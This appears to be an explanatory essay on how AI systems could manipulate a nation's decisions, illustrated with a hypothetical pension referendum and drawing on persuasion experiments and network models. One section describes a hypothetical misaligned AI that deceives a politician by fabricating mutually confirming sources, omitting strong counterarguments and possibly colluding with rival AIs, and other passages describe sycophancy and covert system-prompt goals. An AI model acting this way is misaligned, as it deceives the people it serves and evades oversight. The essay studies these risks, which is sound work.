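# Manipulation of a nation's decisions by AI systems, and how a country could assess the risk

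## What counts as manipulating a nation's decisions

AI manipulation of a nation's decisions is influence through AI systems that bypasses or weakens the reasoning of people who make or shape a country's collective decisions. Collective decisions are choices that bind the whole country, such as elections, referendums, laws and government policies. People ask AI assistants political questions, writers use them to edit and summarise, and officials consult them before drafting policy. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The concern is that influence on this scale could lead a population to make decisions that damage its own long-term interests, whether or not anyone plans it.

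To keep the terms distinct, suppose a country will soon hold a referendum on raising its state pension age from 65 to 68. Supporters cite forecasts that the pension fund will run short in the 2040s. Opponents say that the change would fall hardest on manual workers, who wear out sooner and die younger, and that higher contributions could cover the shortfall. Well-informed people could vote either way.

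### Where an assistant's answer comes from

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers, describes the stages in which it acquires this ability. In pre-training, developers run the model through a very large amount of text, mostly from the internet, and adjust it whenever it predicts badly. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, including the pamphlets of both sides of the pension debate.

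Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and reward it for the kinds of answers human raters prefer. Somebody has to choose the examples, hire the raters and write their instructions. The raters' preferences will push the model towards, for example, either decisive answers about pensions or careful lists of considerations.

The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that a product's operator places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reproduces the default prompt for Meta's Llama 2 model, which includes an instruction to give answers that are "socially unbiased and positive in nature". An operator could add one line about the pension fund running out of money and alter every conversation that follows, without retraining the model. Researchers can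 also use the system prompt to give a model a covert goal, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues did in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study.

People talk to a system built around one or more models, often with web search and content filters attached. A bias towards "yes" or "no" can therefore enter through the training text, the raters, the system prompt or the web pages the system fetches, none of which the voter sees.

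### Persuasion, manipulation and the blurred line between them

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour through communication. Some philosophers keep the word for honest argument, but AI researchers mostly use it in this broader sense. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish persuasion, which a person can at least in principle resist, from coercion, which works through threats or incentives that nobody could be expected to refuse.

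Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and evidence that they can inspect and reject. For example, an assistant might lay out the pension forecasts, state their assumptions and argue for "yes". Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. An assistant manipulates a 63-year-old who has mentioned money worries if it keeps returning to the image of an empty fund to frighten him out of weighing the question, even if each sentence is true. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, for example with an invented deficit figure.

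Nudging is harder to classify. A nudge changes how options are arranged or described but leaves all of them open, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as related to manipulation but distinct from it. Philosophers have not settled whether nudges manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the standard puzzle, in which some evidence suggests that patients accept an operation more readily when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate. The surgeon has to describe the risk in some way, just as an assistant has to mention some pension argument first. Defenders of nudges argue that this excuses them. The entry counters that some bumping is inevitable in a crowded subway car, but it is still wrong to bump a rival out of the door on purpose.

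Attempts to define manipulation exactly tend to exclude familiar cases. Defining it as hidden influence leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which the target notices, and defining it as trickery leaves out emotional blackmail. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) cites the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential campaign, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion and a voiceover insinuates that Barry Goldwater would start a war. Its purpose was obvious, yet it is a textbook example of political manipulation. A definition based on weakened reasoning can include both trickery and pressure, but it leaves borderline cases unclear.

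For AI, that vagueness is worst in the selective use of facts, where Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, doubt that there is a bright line. An assistant might give the voter twelve accurate statements about the fund's deficit and none about roofers with bad knees. She can check each statement but can't easily tell what was left out. One test, which Noggle takes from the political theorist Keith Dowding, is whether the persuader relies on reasons it accepts itself. Noggle notes that this is already hard to apply to a speech with several authors, because it is unclear whose attitudes count. It is even harder to apply to a language model, since researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs or intentions at all. Judging the method of influence rather than the persuader's state of mind avoids that dispute.

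These distinctions lead to two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by the manipulative method itself, and outcome harm is the damage done if the influence changes a belief or action in a way that harms the person. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but that either can lead to outcome harm. In their example, good arguments persuade someone to cook a child a nutritious meal, and the cook has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. In the referendum, an assistant might honestly convince a 60-year-old roofer to vote "yes" and so lose three years of retirement that he badly needed. It might also frighten his neighbour into a vote she would have cast anyway, which is process harm without outcome harm.

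Akbulut and colleagues use propensity, meaning how often a model uses manipulative techniques, as a measurable proxy for process harm. Their proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, meaning how far people's beliefs or behaviour change after talking to the model. Efficacy is the looser proxy because some of the change may come from honest argument, as they acknowledge, and because it doesn't measure whether the change harmed the person.

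### Who could be steering, and whom

Most people think of the manipulator as a foreign state. A rival government that wanted to see its neighbour's finances in trouble could run thousands of AI-written personas who all seem to agree that the pension deficit is a hoax. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) calls this tactic synthetic consensus. The same article describes "LLM grooming", or seeding the internet with text for future models to learn from. Websites made for this purpose can influence people who have never visited them, because an AI assistant may later repeat the hoax claim.

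A domestic campaign can use much the same tools as a foreign one, and it has a better right to take part in the debate. The "no" side in a referendum might offer a pension calculator with a chatbot instructed, in its system prompt, to find out what each visitor fears and play on it. Campaigns exist to persuade, so any objection has to be to the method rather than the aim.

The model's developer has more pervasive access. A company with a stake in private pensions could tune its assistant to favour "yes". More probably, nobody at the company has a view on this referendum, and its staff pass on their own sense of what a responsible answer sounds like. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) describes a particular danger when governments buy such systems, because authority over values then shifts from elected officials to the firms whose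 rules the models follow. A pensions ministry that asks a model for a list of reform options may never learn which options the model's training made less likely to appear.

A model can also steer people's decisions without anyone directing it to. Jones and Bergen distinguish misuse, in which people turn AI to harmful ends, from misalignment, in which a system does harm that its user never intended. For example, a model rewarded in training for firm, satisfying answers might press a recommendation on undecided voters who had only asked how the pension formula works. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on how much intent manipulation requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several answers, including that machines exert only "manipulation-like" influence and that a system manipulates if its designers took too little care to prevent it.

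Finally, AI systems may sway a nation's decision without anyone intending it. Suppose that most of the economics writing on the internet favours later retirement, and that every major assistant has learned from it. Each then gives the case for "yes" slightly more room. This is directional bias, a consistent tilt in a model's output towards one side of a question. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues argue in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that even weak biases could noticeably shift the spread of political beliefs among people who rely on these models for information. Strictly speaking, this is neither manipulation nor persuasion, because no one is trying to influence the vote. A country assessing its risk still has to count it, because the effect on the vote doesn't depend on intent.

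Officials and journalists may be easier to steer than voters. Before the referendum, an official has to draft the question and decide which alternatives go on the ballot. If an AI assistant's briefing leaves out higher contributions, voters may never be offered that option. When someone does this on purpose, Noggle calls it situational manipulation, which changes the choice people face without changing their minds. Journalists and other writers inform both officials and voters. A reporter might ask for a summary of a 300-page actuarial study and get one that omits the table on life expectancy by occupation. The resulting article then reaches a minister and a million other readers, many of whom have never used a chatbot.

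### Against whose interests, and who says so?

So far, "manipulation" has described how influence works. The larger worry also includes the result, which is that the country makes a decision against its own long-term interests. This is the hardest part to define, and there are three possible standards for it.

One is hindsight, which means waiting until 2050 to see whether the fund is solvent and how the roofers have fared. This has the appeal of using real results, but nobody will be able to see what would have happened if the country had voted the other way. A sound decision can also turn out badly because of a war or a market crash. The verdict depends on when someone judges the results and on how they weigh the interests of a 64-year-old worker against those of a child not yet born. Hindsight also cannot help anyone who has to assess the danger before the vote.

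Another standard is what citizens would choose after informed deliberation. Noggle quotes a test from the political theorist James Fishkin, who counts a person as manipulated when a message is meant to change her views in a way that she would reject if she thought it over in good conditions. For a whole country, the test is how people would vote on the pension age if they had time, balanced evidence and a chance to argue with one another. An assessor could gather evidence on this by convening a few hundred randomly chosen citizens, briefing them well and comparing their conclusion with the polls.

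But earlier manipulation may already have shaped the opinions people bring to such a meeting, and the meeting can itself be used to manipulate them further. There may also be no single answer to find. Suppose a third of citizens rank a later pension age first, higher contributions second and smaller pensions third. Another third rank higher contributions first, smaller pensions second and a later age third. The rest rank smaller pensions first, a later age second and higher contributions third. Two thirds then prefer a later age to higher contributions, two thirds prefer higher contributions to smaller pensions, and two thirds prefer smaller pensions to a later age. If citizens vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide which option wins. The political scientist William Riker concluded that in such cases the group has no will for a clever chairman to subvert.

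Under the remaining standard, only the process matters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe what it would protect as collective self-determination, a society's capacity to form shared judgments about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. On this view, the referendum went wrong if something systematically distorted how people formed, contested and revised their opinions, or if institutions stopped responding to them, regardless of whether 68 was the right age.

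The argument for judging only the process is that hindsight and imagined deliberation both let an assessor substitute his own politics for the public's. An economist who favours a reform will easily believe that informed citizens would favour it too, and that a "no" vote must therefore be the result of manipulation. Sarah Skwire made a similar complaint about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that they called certain sales practices manipulative because they thought the resulting purchases were too irrational to explain any other way. The philosopher Mark White has similarly asked how someone who nudges people can know what each person's interests really are. These worries grow when the assessor is a government that has just lost a referendum. El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process partly because people disagree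 much more about whether a given outcome is harmful than about whether manipulation is wrong.

But a test that looks only at the process of influence misses influence that is honest but harmful. If every assistant accurately presents, with its sources, an official forecast that later proves badly mistaken, millions of people may be rationally persuaded to make a poor decision. Such a test can also miss small effects that add up. Noggle recalls the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's worry that advertising as a whole draws people towards private consumption and away from public goods, even though no single advertisement does so. Similarly, a reviewer could read ten thousand conversations about pensions, find each one fair, and miss that they all lean the same way. One can widen the test to cover distortion across a whole society, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in effect do, but someone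 must then say what an undistorted debate would look like, which reintroduces some political judgement.

The process test still seems the best place to start. An assessor can apply it before the vote, and both pension camps could accept its terms. Neither is true of definitions that depend on harmful outcomes, as some legal ones do. To cover the test's blind spot, the assessor should separately measure how far AI influence, including honest influence, moves opinion and in which direction, without judging which side deserved to gain.

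### Reading the size of an effect

Experiments measure such movement in two main units. A percentage-point effect is the difference between the share of people holding a view in the treated group and the share in an untreated control group. If 54% of people who talked to an assistant would vote "yes", compared with 50% of the control group, the effect is 4 percentage points. A standard deviation (SD) effect is the difference in average attitude between the two groups, divided by a measure of how widely attitudes vary among people.

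Opinions and decisions don't always change together. Suppose people rate their agreement with the pension reform from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 votes "yes". In two imaginary countries, an assistant raises the average from 48 to 52. Opinions in the undecided country form a bell curve around the middle, while everyone in the divided country is close to either 10 or 90.

| | Undecided country | Divided country |
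|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 48 → 52 | 48 → 52 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 40 |
| SD effect | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Share voting "yes" | 42% → 58% | 47.5% → 47.5% |
| Percentage-point effect | 16 | 0 |

The same four-point shift reverses the referendum in one country but has no effect in the other, because it can only change the votes of people who were already close to switching sides.

In the experiments that Bengio and colleagues collect, "percentage points" often refers to a change in how strongly people say they agree with a statement, so an effect of 12 points does not necessarily mean that 12 in every 100 voters changed sides. The reported effect also depends on what the control group did. If its members read a one-sided leaflet while the others talked to an assistant, the effect is only how much more the conversation changed people's views than the leaflet did.

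## How small influences could add up to a different national decision

In theory, small influences on individuals could add up to a different national decision. Many voters could make the same mistake, a slant could spread as people talk, or institutions could stop catching errors. Each of these depends on conditions that may not hold.

### When voters share a mistake

The best-known argument that large groups decide well is a theorem the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It covers questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. The pension referendum doesn't quite fit, because voters also disagree about fairness. But the theorem does cover one part of the dispute, which is whether the fund will run short in the 2040s if nothing changes. Suppose for now that the country votes only on that question.

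Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that all voters are equally likely to be right, that each is right more than half the time, and that they err independently. Karge explains in *Bridging Dependence* (2026) that, under these assumptions, adding voters makes a correct majority more likely, and its probability approaches certainty as the group grows. Individual mistakes mostly cancel out, so if each voter is right with probability 0.55, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time.

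Now suppose a share f of the voters stop judging for themselves and adopt one AI assistant's wrong answer. Only the others can still be right, so the correct share of the vote is (1 − f) × 0.55, which falls below one half once f passes about 9.1%. In a country of 10 million voters, 5.5 million would have answered correctly on their own. If 1 million voters follow the assistant, only 55% of the other 9 million, or 4.95 million, answer correctly, and the majority is wrong. A larger electorate doesn't help, because the followers' mistakes no longer cancel out.

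The tipping point depends on how well voters would have done alone:

| Chance that each voter is right alone | Share following a wrong source at which the majority turns wrong |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2.0% |
| 55% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 28.6% |

If the assistant is right, the same dependence helps. With 10% of voters following it, the share voting correctly rises from 55% to 59.5%. If each voter had only a 45% chance of being right, a large electorate would almost certainly choose wrongly, but it would choose correctly once more than 9.1% of voters followed a correct source. Relying on a shared source ties the national result to that source's accuracy, which isn't harmful in itself. Past the tipping point, the majority is right only when the assistant is right. An assistant that is right 90% of the time would therefore leave the country wrong one time in ten, while independent voters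 with a 55% chance each would almost never have been wrong.

An assessor would struggle to detect this dependence in the votes. Karge models the shared source as an "opinion leader" whom each voter follows with some probability. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two voters' answers is the square of that probability. When the probability is at the 9.1% tipping point, the correlation is about 0.008, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical answers.

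The weakest assumption in this example is that voters would otherwise be independent. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors usually see one shared body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, they can all be wrong without copying anyone. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. For example, publishing an official pension forecast may make voters better informed but less independent of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes rival theorems in which very large groups remain fallible, or a small group does best.

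So AI assistants would add to the dependence that newspapers and official statistics already create. An early version of *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the addition could still matter. The first is that people follow the news for a limited part of the day but may use assistants for work, personal decisions and casual conversation. The second is that news outlets make their mistakes in public, where competitors can object, whereas a slanted answer about pensions appears on one person's screen.

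Several competing assistants would be safer than one, but only if they make different mistakes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested this with three models (Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek) that gave trading signals on the same securities. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so using all three was little better than using one. A majority vote among them was right 59.9% of the time, while three independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. Trading signals may be an unusually bad case. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites measurements in which leading models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16–38% of multiple-choice questions.

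A careful voter who checks several assistants may still be misled. Suppose she asks three, each right 70% of the time, and all of them answer that the fund will run short. If their errors are independent, the shared answer is right about 93% of the time, according to the formula that Sasahara and colleagues give. If the three always err together, it is right only 70% of the time. She can't tell from the answers alone which case she is in, and Sasahara and colleagues note that people often treat correlated signals as independent.

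A common source can also change the result of a vote on a question that has no correct answer. Suppose 55% of the country would vote against raising the pension age. An assistant that draws followers from both camps in proportion to their size, and leads them all to vote "yes", reverses the result once it has 9.1% of voters. Few people would adopt an assistant's view so completely, but smaller nudges to more people can produce the same change in the total if they all push in the same direction.

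### How a slant spreads through a social network

People can also pick up an AI's slant without using AI, if their friends use it to write. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, first tested whether such a slant exists. They gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics. Depending on the text, they asked the model to turn an argument into a social media post or improve an existing post, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. They then used a set of five text classifiers to score each original and each edit from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

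The edits shifted posts in consistent directions, and models from different developers tended to shift them the same way. Google's Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable on every topic in the post-improvement test, including feminism, abortion and both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, with the sole exception of atheism. The main analysis leaves out edits that reversed the writer's stance, on the grounds that few people would publish them, but these reversals show the pattern most clearly. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of "against" posts that came back "in favour", then the share of "in favour" posts that came back "against".

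| Topic | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% / 0.4% | 18.8% / 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% / 6.4% | 14.9% / 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% / 1.7% | 5.6% / 0.9% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% / 7.9% | 3.6% / 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% / 19.3% | 3.6% / 1.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than the small Gemma model, but its reversals on feminism and climate change were overwhelmingly in one direction. Some reversals seem to come from misread irony. In one example, a writer mocked the alarm over ice cracking in summer and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A model from the Ministral family returned a sincere appeal for climate action.

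The classifiers make mistakes too. Together they labelled about 87% of the original posts correctly, and Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that human readers check the results. But one test supports the measurements. When the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, its edits mostly shifted in the expected direction.

The tilt in a model's edits only partly matched the opinions it gave when asked directly, with a correlation of 0.41. On atheism, the stated opinions were favourable but the edits were unfavourable. An assessor who only asks a model for its opinions could therefore miss how it slants other people's writing.

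To estimate what such edits might do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard mathematical description of how opinions change as people influence one another. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and revises it in rounds:

new opinion = λ × own starting opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of the opinions that friends appear to hold

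The symbol λ (lambda) stands for stubbornness. Someone with λ close to 1 hardly listens to anyone, and someone with λ close to 0 mostly follows friends. The weights reflect how much each friend matters to that person.

In the original model, friends appear to hold the opinions that they really hold. The extension puts an AI between them:

apparent opinion = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here m is the proportion of the writer's own opinion that remains after the edit, and ν (nu) is the opinion the AI pulls everything towards. The same formula can describe AI-written context that changes how people read a post, such as Grok's explanations of posts on X. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who is connected to everyone in the network and whose opinion never changes.

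Suppose average support for the later pension age starts at 0.48, and everyone polishes their posts with an assistant for which m is 0.9 and ν is 0.68. The first round of edits raises the average post by 0.02, the one-off bias, to 0.50. If λ is 0.3, people give their friends' posts a weight of 0.7, so average opinion rises to 0.494. In the next round, people write from that higher position, the assistant raises their posts to about 0.513, and average opinion reaches 0.503. Each round adds less than the one before, and average opinion settles at about 0.518.

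Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the final shift equals the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

provided that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. The numerator is the weight that people give to others. The denominator reflects the two forces that stop the shift from growing for ever, which are people's attachment to their starting opinions and the loss of part of each opinion in editing.

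| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor when m = 0.9 | 0.7 / 0.37 ≈ 1.9 | 0.4 / 0.64 ≈ 0.6 |
| Final shift from a one-off bias of 0.02 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Average support | 0.48 → 0.518 | 0.48 → 0.493 |

One country therefore amplifies the effect of the same assistant that the other damps. When m is 0.9, the boundary between amplifying and damping is a stubbornness of about 0.47. Even the damped effect includes a lasting change in what people think, though the assistant changed only what they wrote. But as in the earlier example of the divided country, a shift across 0.5 does not necessarily change who wins.

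Real networks don't meet the proof's conditions, because some people have far more followers than others. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore ran simulations on a network of about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million follower links, using measurements of Gemma's edits. In one set, average opinion started out against abortion and stayed there without AI, but became more favourable as more users adopted the editing tool. In another, where 60% of users adopted it, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Shifts were largest when the two camps were almost equal and the AI favoured the smaller one, as might happen in a close referendum. The 8.9 figure is the highest result from many combinations of settings, and if the initial bias is tiny, the shift can still be small even after being multiplied.

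How much of this would happen in a real country depends mainly on how stubborn people are, which the simulations vary but do not measure. Other researchers have tested the original Friedkin-Johnsen model against experiments and real-world data. Tsirtsis and colleagues have not tested the AI version on a live platform, and they call for a large user study to do so. They also do not know how often people would accept the edits. LinkedIn offered a post-improvement tool for more than two years before withdrawing it.

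The simple formula can also give wrong predictions when people's habits change. In further simulations, users became less stubborn as their friends' posts moved away from their starting opinions, and less likely to use AI as their own opinions grew stronger. Lower stubbornness held back the spread of the AI's slant and lower AI use helped it, the opposite of what the formula would suggest. So the formula shows that amplification is possible, but it isn't a reliable way to forecast a particular country's opinion.

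The model also leaves out newspapers, outside events and assistants that lean the other way. If half the country used an assistant with the opposite slant, the two slants could largely offset each other. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar leanings across model families, which makes that offset less likely on the topics they tested.

### When institutions stop correcting errors

A country can survive a bad decision if it notices and reverses it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how this normally works by treating government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, people send demands and information to institutions through votes, petitions, lawsuits and public consultations. In the processing stage, parliaments, courts and agencies weigh this input and decide. In the feedback stage, institutions publish and explain their decisions, so that people can challenge them and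 respond at the next opportunity. For example, if disability claims among roofers double after the pension age rises, published figures and a union campaign could lead to a new parliamentary vote that repairs the damage.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues identify seven ways in which AI could weaken the loop:

| Threat | What it could look like in the pension debate |
|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Everyone discusses the deficit in the same terms, and few mention manual work |
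| Belief reinforcement | Each person's assistant keeps confirming the view that person already had |
| Congested bureaucracy | The ministry receives 400,000 plausible submissions and can read 4,000 |
| Epistemic flood | False deficit figures appear faster than anyone can check them |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can establish why an AI system rejected a hardship claim |
| Normative centralisation | A developer's rules decide which reforms the ministry's assistant treats as reasonable |
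| Power concentration | The government needs fewer workers and taxpayers, and so has less reason to listen to them |

Homogenisation and reinforcement seem to have opposite effects. In homogenisation, people who rely on similarly trained models come to use the same arguments and define the problem in the same way. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues draw on media research which found that news coverage rarely converts people but does influence which issues they think about and how they describe them. They don't predict that everyone will adopt one ideology. Training that rewards safe, uncontroversial answers could further narrow the range of arguments and definitions people use.

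Reinforcement starts from sycophancy, an assistant's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Raters tend to reward agreeable answers, and an assistant with a long memory can tailor its agreement to each person. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it had become too flattering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list three conditions for sycophancy to become a problem for a whole society: assistants replace sources that used to expose people to disagreement, memory and personalisation become common, and companies gain more from keeping users than from correcting them.

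The two effects can happen at once, because one concerns the language of a debate and the other concerns people's conclusions. Supporters and opponents of the later pension age might both argue entirely about the deficit, in near-identical phrases, while each side grows more certain. According to the earlier version of the paper, it is hard to predict which effect would dominate. That depends on how far companies personalise their assistants, how firmly users hold their preferences and what is most profitable.

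Homogenisation makes voters more likely to share a mistake, while reinforcement makes them less likely to shift their opinions together. In the network model, reinforcement would amount to greater stubbornness, which usually weakens a slant as it spreads. But it also makes voters slower to correct a mistake once the evidence is available. An assessor who measured only average opinion could miss this effect, because the average could stay the same while voters became less able to change their minds.

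There are counterarguments to both. AI companies have a commercial reason to build models with more varied ideas, because research depends on that variety. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept this but expect the incentive to be weak in government communications and legal work, where users prefer safe wording. Assistants could also reduce polarisation by explaining opposing views in terms that a user finds sympathetic. Earlier fears of this kind were exaggerated. The same paper notes that social media algorithms had little effect on the political mix of what people read, compared with other influences.

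Congestion can disrupt a government agency without changing anyone's mind. Writing to an agency used to take effort, which kept the number of submissions manageable and showed that the writer cared. Even without advanced AI, activists sent local election offices so many records requests after the 2020 American election that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections to finding documents. A language model could produce thousands of distinct, well-argued submissions for almost nothing.

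Checking identities would stop one person from posing as thousands, but if everyone uses AI to write, officials still can't treat a careful letter as a sign of knowledge or strong feeling. They could use AI to sort the submissions, but its errors would then affect whose views they read. They could also make the forms longer or charge a fee, but this would favour organised groups over individuals.

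False or unverified claims place a similar burden on journalists and public bodies, because checking a claim takes longer than generating one. Opaque decisions weaken the feedback stage. A court can question a human official under oath, but researchers have found that a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. Automated systems can also make more decisions than people can review, and trade secrets can prevent investigators from examining them.

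Power concentration is the most speculative of the seven threats. Governments have historically depended on citizens for taxes, labour and military service, which has given citizens bargaining power. Political scientists have found that states with large oil revenues tend to be less accountable because they depend less on taxpayers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI could have a similar effect if it replaces enough human work. The change would take many years and would make every other error harder to reverse.

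The main objection to this account is that societies adapt, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that AI may leave societies less time to adapt and may weaken the institutions they need to do so. They also report a case that supports the objection. When fake celebrity advertisements spread in Taiwan, the government convened 447 randomly chosen citizens in online discussion groups. Their proposals led to a law that made platforms liable for unsolicited deepfakes, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

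Better-behaved models could help with sycophancy and unreliable explanations, but they would do little about congestion, because officials can still receive more honest, polite submissions than they can read. The paper gives reasons to watch each stage of the loop, but it doesn't estimate how likely any of the seven failures is or how much harm it would do. Its proposed tests include simulations of consultations under heavy AI use, which could begin to provide those estimates.

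### One AI behind many sources

Persuasion experiments usually test a single message or conversation, but a much more capable AI might influence someone through almost everything they read and everyone they ask. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes this argument for an AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely. It assumes the worst case, in which the AI is trying to make someone believe a particular falsehood and training hasn't removed that aim.

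In its central example, such an AI sets out to convince a busy politician that a trusted adviser is secretly undermining her. It tells her so directly. Her chief of staff has also noticed that the adviser is often absent and leaves work to his own AI. A think tank publishes charts showing that his past advice was poor, and letters from constituents demand action on an issue he told her to ignore. When she asks for evidence against the claim, the AI gives her only the weakest counterarguments. The reports and messages seem to confirm one another, but all trace back in some way to the same AI.

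A rough calculation shows why the number of sources matters. Suppose the politician initially gives the accusation a 5% chance of being true, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. Six independent pieces would justify raising her estimate to about 97%. If all six come from one source that is no more reliable than any single piece, they would justify raising it to only about 14%. If that source is lying, they would justify no increase at all. Correlated assistants pose the same problem, but here someone or something has arranged the correlation.

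The essay argues that an AI could mislead a politician without extraordinary eloquence. It would first earn her trust by giving good advice for months or years, and could then highlight some facts and leave out others. If she ignored its warning about a bridge and had to pay for emergency repairs, she would have a good reason to listen next time. She could also be slower than her rivals if she refused to rely on it. The essay claims only that AI could convince people of things somewhat outside normal opinion, such as that an adviser is disloyal, not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

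*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, helps explain why AI influence could differ from present experience. It argues that people evolved to resist manipulation by strangers, so political campaigns change few minds through brief contact. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning in either direction between 2011 and 2017. Partners and close friends probably have much more influence, but persuaders have never had enough people to give every voter that kind of personal attention. An assistant that someone consults every day could provide it. The essay gave a 30% chance that an assistant with this kind of influence would arrive well before more general strategic AI, but called its numbers "very made-up".

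Attention still limits what a manipulator can do, because people have to notice a message before it can persuade them. Field experiments test how often they do. But the limit is weaker for an assistant that people already consult than for an unwanted advertisement, and weaker still if the assistant also selects the news and letters they see.

Rival sources are the other limit, because journalists, opposition parties and competing AI systems could all expose a false accusation. *Powerful misaligned AIs* argues that a rival AI would need both a reason to expose the lie and access to the evidence, and that rival systems might collude. Even if two assistants the politician trusted disagreed openly, she could be unable to decide between them, or could choose one and ignore the other. The paper's suggested precautions include using several AIs with conflicting goals, placed where they can catch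 one another's lies, and preventing copies of one system from coordinating through a large shared memory.

A commenter on the essay doubts that the result would differ so much from politics today. Technical advisers often exaggerate threats in their own field or have political biases, and democracies have survived them. The commenter thinks the real danger would come if events moved so fast that leaders could no longer understand the choices and had to defer to AI on everything. The author replies that a human adviser could rarely influence all the other people a leader might consult, and that leaders used to do more of the thinking themselves.

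The disagreement is partly about how capable the AI would be, and no current experiment can settle it. But the argument about rival sources is stronger for a referendum than for a decision based on an official's private briefing. In a referendum, the losing side has good reason to look for lies and can publish what it finds. Fewer people read a private briefing, and those harmed by an omission may never learn of it.

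## Controlled experiments on political persuasion

Researchers have had tens of thousands of people talk with an AI to measure how much the conversation changes their political views. In a typical experiment, a participant rates a policy from 0 to 100, spends about ten minutes exchanging text messages with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rates the policy again. A control group chats about something neutral or has no conversation. Because researchers assign participants to groups at random, any difference in the final ratings beyond sampling noise comes from the conversation.

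Most of the results are shifts in average agreement on that scale, which don't reveal how many people changed sides.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest study of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in 2025. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants needed to stay for only two turns to be paid, but stayed for seven on average. Across all versions tested, a conversation moved agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with the control group.

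Conversation accounts for part of the persuasive effect. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved people by 2.9 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but their study was smaller.

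The *Science* experiments then varied the model, its training and its instructions to see what increased the effect.

| Change | Extra movement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pre-training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with leading commercial models | 0.6 |
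| Further training on 9,000 successful conversations | 0.3, within sampling noise |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are about the same size but differ in how OpenAI post-trained them. That difference affected persuasiveness more than the 3.2-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in pre-training computation. Overall, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions raised it by up to 27%.

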